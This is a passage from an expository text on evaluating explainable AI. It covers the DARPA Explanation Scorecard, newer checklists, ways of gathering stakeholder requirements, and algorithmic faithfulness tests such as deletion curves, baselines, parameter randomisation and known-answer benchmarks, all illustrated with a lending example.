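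A system's level is the highest that any part of its explanation reaches, even if the system doesn't offer everything below that level. Saliency maps, which highlight the important regions of an image, would put a system at level 1. A system that also gave correctly classified examples and decision rules would be at level 4. The levels apply to any audience; a separate tool, the Stakeholder Playbook, covers what different audiences need.

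The order of the levels has changed. In the earlier version that Mueller and colleagues describe, examples of failures ranked above the AI's reasoning, diagnosis of failures ranked highest, and general descriptions of the system's mechanism had their own level. The designers changed the scale after talking with developers and trying it out, so the order reflects their judgement of what supports deeper thinking.

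### Thirty-four systems and three raters

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* reports a trial on published systems. A literature search found 165 reports, and the researchers kept the 33 that described an explainable system and showed explanations a machine had actually generated. One report covered two systems, so there were 34 systems to score.

Two raters first scored the systems independently and agreed on about 50% of them. After discussing their differences and changing some scores, they agreed on about 70%. A third rater then scored the systems. After further discussion and a few more changes, pairs of raters agreed on 70% to 87% of the systems, and after a final discussion they agreed on all of them.

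The raters had trouble deciding what counts as a success. They decided that when a film recommender reported how many people liked a film, this did not count as the AI being right, because the recommender was only passing on data. The lender's original list of three similar borrowers has the same defect. It describes what happened to the borrowers but not what the model would have predicted, so it shows neither successes nor failures of the model until the lender adds the model's estimates.

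The raters placed nine systems at level 1, three at level 2, two at level 3, six at level 4, none at level 5, twelve at level 6 and two at level 7. One system for analysing self-driving vehicle accidents diagnosed failures, but it also let users explore what would have happened under other conditions, so the highest-level rule put it at 6. (The paper's conclusion mentions 11 reports at levels 6 and 7, but its scores for individual systems put 14 there.) The paper presents the results as a sign of progress, since five of eleven systems in an earlier analysis had offered nothing beyond level 1.

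The lender has reason to be cautious about these scores. The raters initially agreed 50% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but far from good. Two people assigning levels at random, in the proportions of the final results, would agree about 24% of the time. The raters reached 100% agreement by discussing their scores. All three were authors of the paper, and they were revising the definitions as they scored. They did not then apply the final definitions to a new set of systems.

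Some of the final scores also look inconsistent. The paper describes two image-retrieval systems in almost the same words, saying that users could mark which retrieved images belonged to a category, but one received level 6 and the other level 7. It also describes the explanations from a loan system and a medical system as counterfactuals. The loan system, which told applicants what income would have got them the loan, received level 6, while the medical system, which listed the conditions under which it would have predicted shock, received level 4.

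The paper responds that the concepts are subtle, that scoring explanations requires judgement, and that any quantitative method would also depend on categories that somebody has to apply. It adds that reviewing many different systems improved the definitions, and that having to hold their discussions remotely hampered the raters. These are fair reasons for revising a new instrument, but they don't show whether outsiders would agree when they use the finished one. This would be easy to test by having two people from another institution score twenty new systems without consulting each other.

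### What a level leaves out

The levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The paper notes that a system at level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at level 3. A lender that averaged the levels of its products would get a number without a clear meaning.

The highest-level rule ignores everything a system offers below its top level. Suppose one vendor's product reaches level 5 by giving the officers an attribution, examples of successes and failures, the model's rules and a diagnosis of its typical mistakes. A competitor's product gives them a single automatically generated counterfactual: "With debts of 4,000 euros, the loan would have been granted." The raters in the trial gave level 6 to systems whose counterfactuals came from the machine rather than from the user's own questions. The competitor's product would therefore rank higher,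 though most officers would surely learn more from the first.

A system's level also doesn't indicate whether its explanations faithfully describe how it works. One system in the trial produced written reasons for the moves of an agent playing the video game Frogger. The raters put it at level 4, the AI's reasoning, while noting that the texts did not describe how the agent worked. If the lender's model were a language model, its statement that it weighs debts against income could earn the same level even if it had actually penalised an application for arriving after midnight. The reoffending predictor whose explanations sometimes contradicted its own predictions was at level 6 because it also offered counterfactuals. Dodge and Burnett explain that its explanations cited similar people, although the classifier did not use similarity to make its decisions.

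*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* presents the Scorecard as a tool intended to describe support for the user's thinking, not as a formal measure of explainability. An unfaithful explanation can support a great deal of thinking while misrepresenting the model, so developers need to test faithfulness separately before they rely on a high Scorecard level.

### Do higher levels produce better understanding?

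Mueller and colleagues wrote that the order of the levels in the earlier version doesn't imply which level will work best in a given case. They supposed, however, that higher levels generally give users more relevant information for explaining the system to themselves. The 2023 paper leaves open whether higher levels go with better ratings of goodness or satisfaction, more trust, or richer mental models. It suggests using the levels as the independent variable in experiments.

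Older results support the supposition weakly or not at all. Mueller and colleagues cite research by Lamia Alam in which written rationales, roughly level 4, did not make users of a simulated diagnosis system more satisfied. They took this to hint that visualisations and examples, which the Scorecard places lower, might be more powerful. Dodge and Burnett describe another study, which tested the explanations of a game-playing agent that later received level 3 in the trial. Four groups of participants, one of which saw no explanations, predicted the agent's next action, and no group clearly did best. On some decisions nearly everyone was right and on others nearly everyone was wrong, whatever they had seen, so the study may have been unable to detect a moderate benefit.

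Other researchers have compared explanations at different levels. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* presented cardiovascular professionals with feature scores, decision rules and counterfactuals for the same patient, which correspond roughly to levels 1, 4 and 6, and interviewed them about each. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* gathered ten clinicians' views on how understandable and actionable different explanations were. Such studies record professionals' opinions of explanations, but a direct test of the Scorecard would have to measure their understanding. The lender could check that explanations at levels 1, 4 and 6 are equally faithful, give each to a different group of officers, and compare how well the groups predict the model's decisions on new applications.

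An effect could also be reversed for some users. Higher levels require more inference, and the 2023 paper notes that some people take an AI's output as given and don't want to go deeper. An officer with forty files to clear by the evening may read four lines of text but ignore an interactive tool.

### Checklists from 2025

Newer instruments address some of these weaknesses. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, object that the Scorecard reduces each system to a single number, and their scoresheet records a profile instead. The assessor notes which types of question the system can answer, including "why?", "why not?" and "what if?", whether its answers cover past or future behaviour, and whether it generates them automatically. The scoresheet also covers general information on how the system works and how well, and whether individual explanations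 indicate their confidence and scope. In the paper's example of scope, salary may be the key factor in a loan decision only while other factors stay within a certain range.

The scoresheet also has an item that both older instruments lack, called "veracity". The assessor rates, as high or low, how reliably the explanations reflect the system's actual reasons, and records what the developers did to ensure this. An explanation generated directly from the model that made the decision, or from a log of what it did, can earn a high mark. If the explanation comes from a separate stand-in model, the developers have to show that the two models match, for example by changing the stated reason in a hypothetical case and seeing whether the decision changes. The lender's attribution and its language model's statement could both reach a respectable level on the Scorecard, but to fill in the veracity item,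 somebody would have to ask where each came from. Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to a range of systems to show that it is usable and general. This shows that its makers can fill it in, which is a weaker result than agreement among independent assessors.

In medicine, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes 14 items and divides the work by expertise. Clinicians rate an explanation's relevance, coherence with medical knowledge and actionability on four-point scales. Data scientists handle technical items such as correctness, confidence and consistency. The paper advises against adding the clinical ratings together, except to get a rough impression of usability, because each measures something different. It also recommends using several experts, since their reasoning varies.

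Some checklist items produce findings that developers can act on directly. For troubleshooting, the team compares the main factors behind correct predictions with those behind incorrect ones. If the lender found that time in the job was unusually prominent in wrong predictions of default, it would have a clue to the problem with self-employed borrowers. Under actionability, the authors give the example of a patient's time in hospital, which predicts deterioration but can't be changed by a doctor, and suggest that such factors need not appear on the main display. A lender should hesitate to follow that advice, because a refused applicant may be entitled to know about the late payments even though they can't be undone.

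All 14 items on the checklist apply both to development and to evaluation in clinical settings. The checklist is provisional. When it was published, it still had to go through a consensus process with a wider group of experts and be tested in the field.

### Setting a target and grading a result

The 2023 paper describes two ways to use the Scorecard. Developers can use it early in the design to choose the depth of explanation they want, then build the system to provide it. They or independent evaluators can also use it to grade explanations that already exist.

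Choosing a target shows developers what work lies ahead. The lender's officers have to catch the model's mistakes, so the lender might aim for level 5. It would then have to collect cases in which the model was wrong and find out why, well before the launch. For the letter to applicants, a reliable counterfactual may be enough, without the rules or the diagnosis. Mueller and colleagues report that they found the Scorecard useful for formative evaluation because it helped developers understand their own approach and its weaknesses. According to the 2023 paper, developers in the DARPA programme generally found it interesting and used it to think about what they might add.

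Disagreements between raters do little harm at this stage. If one developer puts the list of past borrowers at level 1 and another puts it at level 2, they will find out within minutes that nobody included the model's estimates. The order of the levels also matters little, because the team can pick whatever its users lack.

A checklist has to meet a higher standard when it is used to grade systems. If the head of lending decides to buy only systems at level 6 or above, vendors have an incentive to add a counterfactual sentence and do nothing more. The buyer can reduce this problem by recording every level a product offers instead of only the highest, using assessors with no stake in the sale, and requiring separate evidence of faithfulness. A one-level disagreement between assessors would prompt useful discussion in a design team, but here it could still decide who gets the contract.

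## How do the people who need explanations shape them during development?

An assessor with a checklist has to guess what a loan officer or a refused applicant needs from an explanation. Developers could ask these people before building anything, but few do. Nguyen and Zhu (2022) observed in *Towards Better User Requirements* that researchers in explainable AI mostly follow their own intuition and consult users only to check a finished design.

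Even people who know a business can guess wrong about which explanations its staff will want. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at BMW, where a model recommends how much of a repair the company should pay for once the warranty has expired. The team expected staff to prefer explanations in the form of rules, because the company already used a rule-based system, and expected managers to want an overview of the model. Surveys contradicted both guesses. Staff wanted the main factors behind individual recommendations, and they preferred text to charts.

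### From roles to testable requirements

The first step is usually to list the stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses, builds, buys, oversees or is affected by the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four roles: developers, operators who use the outputs to make decisions, validators who check fairness and compliance, and subjects whom the system makes decisions about. For the lender, these are the developer, the loan officer, the regulator and the applicant.

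People in the same category may need different explanations. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* uses "model consumers" both for people who receive a loan decision and for people who make one. A lender that used this category might write one explanation for both, although the loan officer has to judge the model and the applicant has to decide what to do next.

The developers then find out what each role needs. Asking "Would you like an explanation?" doesn't work well. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people always say yes because they see no disadvantage. Developers learn more by asking people what they would do in a familiar situation. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) points out that users who cannot specify an algorithm can still describe the actions they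 want to take. The lender could hand an officer the refused application and ask what the officer would check, whom they would call and what would make them overrule the model.

Klünder compared three ways of asking about explanation needs at a German IT consulting company whose staff use personnel management software: two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey with 188 usable responses. The survey produced the most needs but many duplicates, while the interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent. People named more needs, and more varied ones, when they could talk freely before seeing a list of common types, such as privacy or system behaviour. Interviews that started with the list were also shorter, at about 12 minutes on average compared with 16, which may explain part of the difference. The why-not mentality may also inflate the number of needs people name, so a longer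 list isn't necessarily better.

In interviews, people express wishes such as "I want to understand why", which nobody can test. Developers have to turn each wish into a task a person can do with the explanation, and decide in advance what counts as success.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Decide whether to correct the file, wait or apply again | Seven out of eight readers find a planted error in an invented file and name one change that would lead to a loan |
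| Loan officer | Notice when the model is probably wrong | Officers pick out most of the misjudged borrowers in a set of past cases without rejecting the model's correct estimates |
| Developer | Find the cause of a wrong estimate | A developer who didn't build the feature discovers within an hour that the model counts a new contract as a new job |
| Regulator | Detect a disadvantage for a whole group | An auditor can work out how time in the job affects people returning from caring for a child |

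Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet partly for writing such specifications. A buyer could use it to require that a system answer "how to be?" questions, which ask what would have to change to get a certain outcome. Applicants would then get a counterfactual, but the lender would still have to test whether they can use it.

Testing can begin before any explanation software exists, because the first prototypes can be letters written by a person about invented applications. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023) used example explanations in interviews with several types of stakeholder. The interviewers asked people which aspects they preferred and checked their understanding with questions about the content.

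Suppose the lender shows a draft counterfactual to five people and asks what they would do next. Two of them conclude that paying off 5,000 euros of debt guarantees them a loan. The developers add to the explanation that this holds only if nothing else in the file changes, then test the new version on five other people, because the first five now know about the problem. A trial this small can reveal a misreading but not how common it is.

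Prototypes also need to be concrete. BMW's first survey described the explanation methods only in text, and respondents called all of them useful and showed little preference among them. Haas and colleagues suspect that many hadn't understood the differences between the methods. A second survey, with pictures and example cases, produced clearer preferences.

### The Stakeholder Playbook

A team that cannot interview people in every role can start from answers others have collected. The Stakeholder Playbook lists the needs of nine groups of roles, from lawyers and buyers to trainers and end users. The first version was published as a preprint, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) gives a full account of the study behind it.

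They interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average, or a little over three minutes for each of seven planned questions:

1. Does your organisation use any AI systems?
2. Do you rely on one in your own job?
3. If so, what explanation of its workings did you receive?
4. Would learning more about the workings of such systems interest you, so that you could use them better?
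5. What do you feel you need to know about an AI system?
6. What do you need to know to carry out your responsibilities properly?
7. Have you had experiences with AI systems in which more knowledge would have helped?

The interviewers adapted some questions to each participant's role and asked for details whenever a participant mentioned a particular case. The researchers then sorted the answers into three categories.

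- "Desirements" are capabilities that people wish they had and believe would improve their work. Trainers, for example, want a large collection of edge cases, in which the system is close to the limits of what it can handle.
- Access requirements concern the people and information that someone must be able to reach. End users want to contact trusted developers and to "poke around" in the system by changing its inputs.
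- Cautions are warnings for developers. One is that end users sometimes don't care how the system works. Another is that they need further explanation whenever the data or the working conditions change.

The researchers were surprised when four participants said that they, or people in other roles, did not care or did not need to know how the system works, because the DARPA programme had assumed that everybody needs explanations. Only three explicitly said that they wanted an explanation of how it works. This indifference is more convincing because question 4 practically invites a yes. But eleven participants said that they or other stakeholders sometimes need to examine the technical details. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the contradiction to differences in skills, immediate goals and ways of thinking, and to the fact that most people have more than one role.

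All but two participants had experience in several roles, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way. The preprint therefore recommends speaking of roles instead of assigning each person to a fixed group. At the lender, a senior officer who also trains new staff needs to know the model's typical mistakes for both jobs.

Participants wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They asked about the data more often than about the algorithm, and at least eleven raised questions such as whether the training data matched their own cases. They also wanted access to people, and one described sitting next to a developer and asking "a lot of dumb questions". A loan officer might therefore get more from examples of self-employed borrowers the system misjudged, and from being able to call a developer, than from a better attribution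 chart.

The sample was narrow. Sixteen of the 18 participants were men, and all 18 were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. Many had worked with military systems such as command and control. They took part as professionals, not as people affected by a system's decision, so the table Hoffman and colleagues compiled has no row for someone like the refused applicant. The researchers call the Playbook "a first pass" and acknowledge that other people might find other themes in the interviews.

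No published study appears to show that developers who use the Playbook produce better explanations. The tool's online guide, XAITK's *Stakeholder Playbook*, lists the need for more interviews as a limitation and mentions no such study. Winikoff and colleagues drew on the interviews for their scoresheet, which suggests that other researchers find the answers useful. One could test the Playbook by giving it to half of a group of design teams, having the other half spend the same time on their own interviews, and comparing how well users perform with the resulting explanations.

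### From information to action

The Playbook records what people want to know, but developers also need to know what people would do with the information. Mansi and colleagues catalogued such actions by interviewing nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing a student in a course. Each looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what they would do.

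The catalogue connects 12 categories of information with 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions are interactions with the AI system, such as requesting more information, and 17 take place outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing a recommendation with one's own knowledge. Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, compared with 270 for external actions and 200 for interactions with the system. The mock-up didn't respond to clicks, so these figures describe intentions and might differ in real work. Still, they suggest that developers who only record clicks would miss much of how people use an explanation.

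The category mentioned most often was information from trusted sources outside the model, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. For a loan officer, this could mean showing the lender's credit policy beside the attribution.

To use the catalogue, developers write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then observe whether it does. The lender might expect officers to overrule the model more often after seeing its errors on self-employed borrowers. If the officers instead forward self-employed applicants' files to a senior colleague, the developers could add a way to send the explanation with the file.

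Mansi and colleagues also found that participants did not distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the interface, and called all of it "the system", including a "contact us" button. This makes feedback easy to misread. In an example based on a real tool for identifying children at risk, a welfare worker complains that the system doesn't fit how they work. The worker means that nothing on the screen helps them change a decision about which child to investigate, but the developers think the prediction model uses the wrong variables.

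The same could happen at the lender if an officer reports that "the system is wrong about self-employed people". The risk estimate may be too high, the attribution may blame the wrong factor, or the screen may offer no way to record that a new contract isn't a new job. To find out which, the developers should ask which file the officer had open, what the officer was trying to do and what on the screen got in the way. A low rating for "the explanation" may also reflect dislike of the model's decisions. The lender can reduce this confusion by comparing two explanations of the same decisions on otherwise identical screens.

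Mansi and colleagues describe their findings as formative. Their catalogue of actions draws on fourteen people from two professions, so it cannot be complete. The welfare example shows how to apply the catalogue but does not test whether using it improves a system.

### Which users does an explanation fail, and on which cases?

Average results can hide that an explanation helps some users and misleads others. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues looked for such differences among 69 participants, who each made 17 predictions about the moves of a program playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Thirty-four saw the original explanations, and the other 35 saw a version that the developers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles.

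Researchers usually mark such predictions right or wrong, which ignores how wrong they are. Hamid and colleagues used a measure devised by Koujalgi and colleagues:

loss in value = the program's value for the move it chose − the program's value for the move the participant predicted

The value of a move was the program's estimated percentage chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Hamid and colleagues ignored the sign of the result, so a larger number always meant a worse prediction.

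The lender could adapt this by showing officers four applications and asking which one the model will rate as safest. Suppose the model's estimates are 12%, 13%, 24% and 31%. An officer who chooses the application at 13% is off by 1 percentage point and one who chooses the application at 31% is off by 19, but marking answers only as right or wrong would count the two mistakes as equal.

In the game study, right-or-wrong marking found a difference between the two versions on only one of the 17 moves, whereas loss in value found differences on six. Participants' comments suggested that the cause was the revised version's list of the program's top five options for its previous move. On three of the six moves, the game was continuing much as before, and the list helped people predict what came next. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, so the list was out of date, and participants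 who had seen it chose one of its moves significantly more often than those who hadn't.

Hamid and colleagues also divided participants by their answers to a questionnaire on problem-solving styles. One group had at least three of five traits, including caution with technology and a preference for gathering all the information before acting. On one move, the revised explanations made this group's predictions worse but left the others' largely unaffected. On another move, the revised explanations helped this group and made no difference to the rest.

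These subgroup results are only leads for further work. The researchers identified the six moves by visible differences in plots, and with 17 moves and small groups, some differences would arise by chance. The problem with the outdated list is better supported, because there is both a statistical test and a plausible cause. Such leads are still useful during development. If new loan officers predicted the model well for salaried applicants but badly for the self-employed, the developers would know which explanations to revise and whom to invite to the next trial.

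### Can people say what will help them?

More than a third of the participants who saw the list of top moves praised it in their comments, although it misled people on three of the moves. Critics could therefore object to the whole procedure, arguing that what people say they want is a poor guide for developers if people like explanations that mislead them.

This objection applies to the BMW study. In the final survey, 23 employees chose their favourite format and tended to agree that the explanations increased their trust and would help them finish faster. Haas and colleagues did not measure whether decisions became better or faster, and they note that greater trust can lead to over-reliance. A statistical test also found no difference between the groups, and they concluded from this that all the groups agreed. But two of the groups had only six people each, so the test could easily have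 missed a real disagreement.

Researchers have tried to avoid asking people, but Klünder reports that biometric data cannot yet reliably predict when someone needs an explanation. Relying on the designers' judgement is no safer, since the team at BMW guessed wrong about its own colleagues.

The objection is strongest when developers let people vote on formats, because people know much more about their own work than about which format will help them with it. One doctor in the study by Mansi and colleagues wanted a reply to a medical question within 20 minutes. A teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system. Another, told that a model was 95% accurate, asked "what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" Each identified a need that developers would not have found by asking people to compare charts, though none proposed a design. The lender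 can therefore let officers and applicants say what an explanation must enable them to do, and choose between designs by testing whether they can do it.

### When stakeholders disagree

Giving each role its own explanation resolves some disagreements. Hoffman and colleagues mention an IBM demonstration in which a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist see different interfaces for the same loan scenario. The lender could produce the applicant's letter, the officer's screen and the regulator's report from the same calculations, so that they are less likely to contradict each other.

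Other conflicts remain, such as when applicants want to know exactly how low their debts would have to be, but the fraud team fears that people will then understate their debts. This is partly a factual question, because a false figure gains the applicant little if the lender checks debts against a credit register. If the conflict persists, someone has to decide whose need takes priority.

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) draws on Mitchell and colleagues' scheme for classifying stakeholders by their power, the urgency of their claims and their legitimacy. A stakeholder has legitimacy if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. The refused applicant has an urgent and legitimate claim but almost no power over the design, while the head of lending has a lot. A company selling the model may have the power to conceal the model's failures, but it has no legitimate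 claim to hide them from the officers who depend on the model. One of Hoffman and colleagues' participants had seen companies promote AI while "no one wanted to talk about the warts or the limitations".

The scheme helps to separate influence from entitlement, but it does not settle conflicts between two legitimate claims. Before launch, the lender may have only enough money either to test the applicants' letter properly or to build a diagnostic tool for its developers, which would eventually benefit applicants too. Developers' needs often take priority. Haas and colleagues cite a finding by Bhatt and colleagues that most explanations in deployed systems serve engineers debugging the model rather than the people its decisions affect. Engineers are also much easier to consult than refused applicants, who have no reason to come back.

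Dhar and colleagues stress that designing an explanation involves deciding whose understanding matters. The lender can make that decision openly by setting a minimum standard for every role before it pays for extras. It would delay the launch until applicants could find the planted error in their file, even if the developers were satisfied with their tools. It would also need to pay some refused applicants to take part, because its officers can only guess how the letter reads to someone who needed the money.

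## How is a computed explanation checked against the model?

Readers of a refusal letter cannot tell whether it is faithful, because they cannot see the model. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, therefore recommend testing the part of a system that computes explanations separately from the part that presents them. User studies suit the presentation, but the computation needs mostly algorithmic tests. Stumpf and colleagues would run the algorithmic tests first, so that nobody spends a user study on an explanation that is mathematically unsound. (Whether a good score also means that people will understand the model better is a separate question.)

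### Deleting inputs in order of importance

If an input matters to a model, removing it should change the output. The deletion test applies this idea to a whole ranking of inputs. Suppose a very simple lending model computes a score in favour of refusal:

score = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

Here a stands for debts, b for late payments and c for a short time in the job, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One applicant has 1 for all three, so the score is 1. Deleting an input means setting it to 0.

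An attribution ranks the inputs a, b, c. The tester deletes them in that order and gets scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, then plots the scores against the share of inputs deleted and calculates the area under the line. Each step is a third of the total width, and its average height is halfway between the scores before and after it:

(0.75 + 0.35 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40

The reverse order gives scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and an area of 0.60. A lower area is better, because the score falls early if the most important inputs are removed first. The six possible orders have an average area of 0.50, so a method needs an area below that to beat guessing.

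The insertion test starts with all inputs at 0 and restores them in order of claimed importance. Restoring a, b and c in that order gives scores of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with an area of 0.60. A higher area is better in this test, but readers of published results need to check whether higher or lower is better for the measure used. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the model's answer flips instead of how far its score falls, so a higher deletion area is better in that paper.

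Well-known methods can score worse than a random order. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory, had a worse average insertion score than a random order.

Both tests use only the ranking. An attribution of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 gets the same 0.40 as the correct 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, although it exaggerates the effect of the debts. A metric called infidelity detects this exaggeration. It compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs, and averages the squared difference over many alterations. If the tester deletes the debts, the exaggerated attribution predicts a drop of 0.9, but the score falls by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.16. The correct attribution predicts the drop of 0.5, so its error is 0.

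### What should replace a deleted input?

The model requires a number in every field, so the tester has to replace a deleted value with another, which researchers call the baseline. Zero is an awkward baseline for the lender's real model because having zero debts is excellent for an applicant but having zero savings is not.

The baseline can change which ranking is best. Suppose another applicant has a = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 1. Setting a, b and c to 0 one at a time lowers the score by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, so the best order is b, c, a. If the tester adds random noise instead, the expected change depends only on the weights, and debts (a) have the largest effect.

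In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. Methods that in effect multiply each weight by the input's value get the best deletion scores when the baseline is zero, while methods based on the plain gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each input, score best when the baseline is uniform noise. Both types of method describe the model correctly, but they measure different properties of it.

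Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline. The insertion ranking was steadier, but this was because insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. A method could score well just by quickly making the image more like the training data. Most of the deletion score came from more natural images.

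Deletion can also produce loan applications that make no sense, such as one with no income, no job and a long record of on-time payments. The training data contain no such applicant, so the model's estimate may be arbitrary. If the estimate changes, the tester cannot tell whether the deletion removed important information or just made the application unlike the training data.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, with mixed results.

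- A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content. This may put the evidence back, though. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the tester deletes the snow and the generator paints more of it.
- Picard and colleagues computed a special baseline image for each model, one that sends no signal to its final layer. It removed more information than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training data. However, it improves the trade-off without eliminating it, and the search for the image may not find the best one.
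- An earlier proposal, SRG, was meant to make rankings consistent across baselines. Picard and colleagues found that they still varied with a wider range of methods and baselines.
- Developers can train the model on incomplete inputs, so that deletion no longer creates anything unfamiliar. The FunnyBirds benchmark does this with artificial birds, some of which lack a beak or wings. A lender could do the same only if it was willing to use the model trained in this way, since otherwise it would be testing a different model from the one that refuses people.

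For loans, the purpose of the explanation helps determine the baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the notices in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing an applicant. Because such a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, the paper recommends comparing the applicant with someone who would only just qualify. One example in the official guidance similarly uses average scores among applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo allows this kind of baseline, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Compared with that profile, debts that are ordinary among approved borrowers could look like a reason for refusal.

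### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that heatmaps explaining image classifiers can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. Their test compares explanations computed before and after the model's learned parameters are replaced with random ones. The replacement removes everything the model learned, so the explanation should change. If it stays much the same, it reflects the input and not the model. If the lender used a method that always gave the highest score to the largest number on the form, that method would fail this test.

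*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a typical pass on a parameter randomisation test. Its maps resembled edge drawings, so the researchers randomised all the model's parameters and compared the old and new maps for 100 images. The average correlation was 0.278, and the overlap between the selected regions was only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Passing a parameter randomisation test is weak evidence, because a method that returned random numbers would also pass. The result also depends on which parameters the tester randomises. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, testers may randomise the whole network, single layers, or one layer after another from the top or bottom. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried several versions on five layers. Randomising the layers cumulatively left correlations between −0.24 and 0.30 with the original explanation. Randomising the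 fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, so a tester who had tried only that layer might have rejected the method.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a supplementary check because the top-down version has known shortcomings. Hedström and colleagues proposed averaging the results over noisy copies of each input. This makes the comparison steadier, but a method that outputs random numbers can still pass.

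### Models whose true answer is known

The most direct check is to compare an explanation with the correct one. But nobody knows the correct attribution for a real lending model, because a model may rely on shortcuts that people would never expect, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore construct data, and sometimes the model itself, so that they know the correct attribution in advance.

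In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one type of behaviour. The simplest computes a weighted sum, like the loan score above. In another, one input can cancel the effect of a second, as when savings stop counting in an applicant's favour because they are borrowed. In a third, the weight of one input depends on another. For example, salary might count differently for older and younger clients. The table gives the mean squared error of five methods, where 0 is perfect.

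| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |

All five methods get the weighted sum right, so a buyer learns very little from success on an easy case. LIME and KernelSHAP approximate the model with a linear formula, which works less well when inputs interact. Shapley value sampling averages the effect of adding each input in many different orders, which lets it detect cancellation better than the others.

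Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) ran a larger comparison in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They tested nine explanation methods on images, time series and tables, though not every method on every type of data. None was consistently close to the ground truth. The best similarity score was 0.380 for images and 0.522 for time series, where 1 is perfect.

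On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.980 and the next best method 0.784. The gradient had an advantage because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined an input's true importance as the effect of lowering it by one step out of a hundred, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. Lee and colleagues mostly derived their correct answers by setting inputs to 0, which suits other methods. Known-answer benchmarks thus still depend on how importance is defined. For example, the lender may care about the effect of a small reduction in debts but not the effect of having no debts at all, or the reverse.

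Handwritten networks are also much simpler than real ones, while a trained network may not have learned the intended rule. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They then tested a method that deletes parts of the prompt in turn to identify the trigger. It scored a perfect 1.000 on a version of the model that gave the reply reliably, but 0.078 on a less reliable version. The lower score may reflect the model's behaviour more than any fault in the method.

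### Measuring stability

To assess stability, the tester needs one measure of how similar two inputs are and another of how similar their explanations are. The lender could make 50 copies of an application with trivial changes, such as 10 euros more in savings. It would discard any copy whose estimated risk changed noticeably, since a faithful explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour does. It would then record the largest change in any entry of the attribution. The explanation is stable if debts add 11 points in the original and between 10 and 12 in the copies, but not if they add only 3 in one copy.

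Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on networks whose slope changes abruptly. The instability scores of seven methods ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 on the handwritten networks, but on trained networks they ranged from 1.0 for Shapley value sampling to 96.6 for a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that researchers should not generalise from a single method, because stability depends on the combination of method and model. A vendor's stability figure for another bank's model is therefore of little use to the lender.

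An explanation can also easily be stable without being faithful. A letter that gives every applicant the same three reasons is perfectly stable, but it would fail the randomisation test.

### Why the metrics disagree

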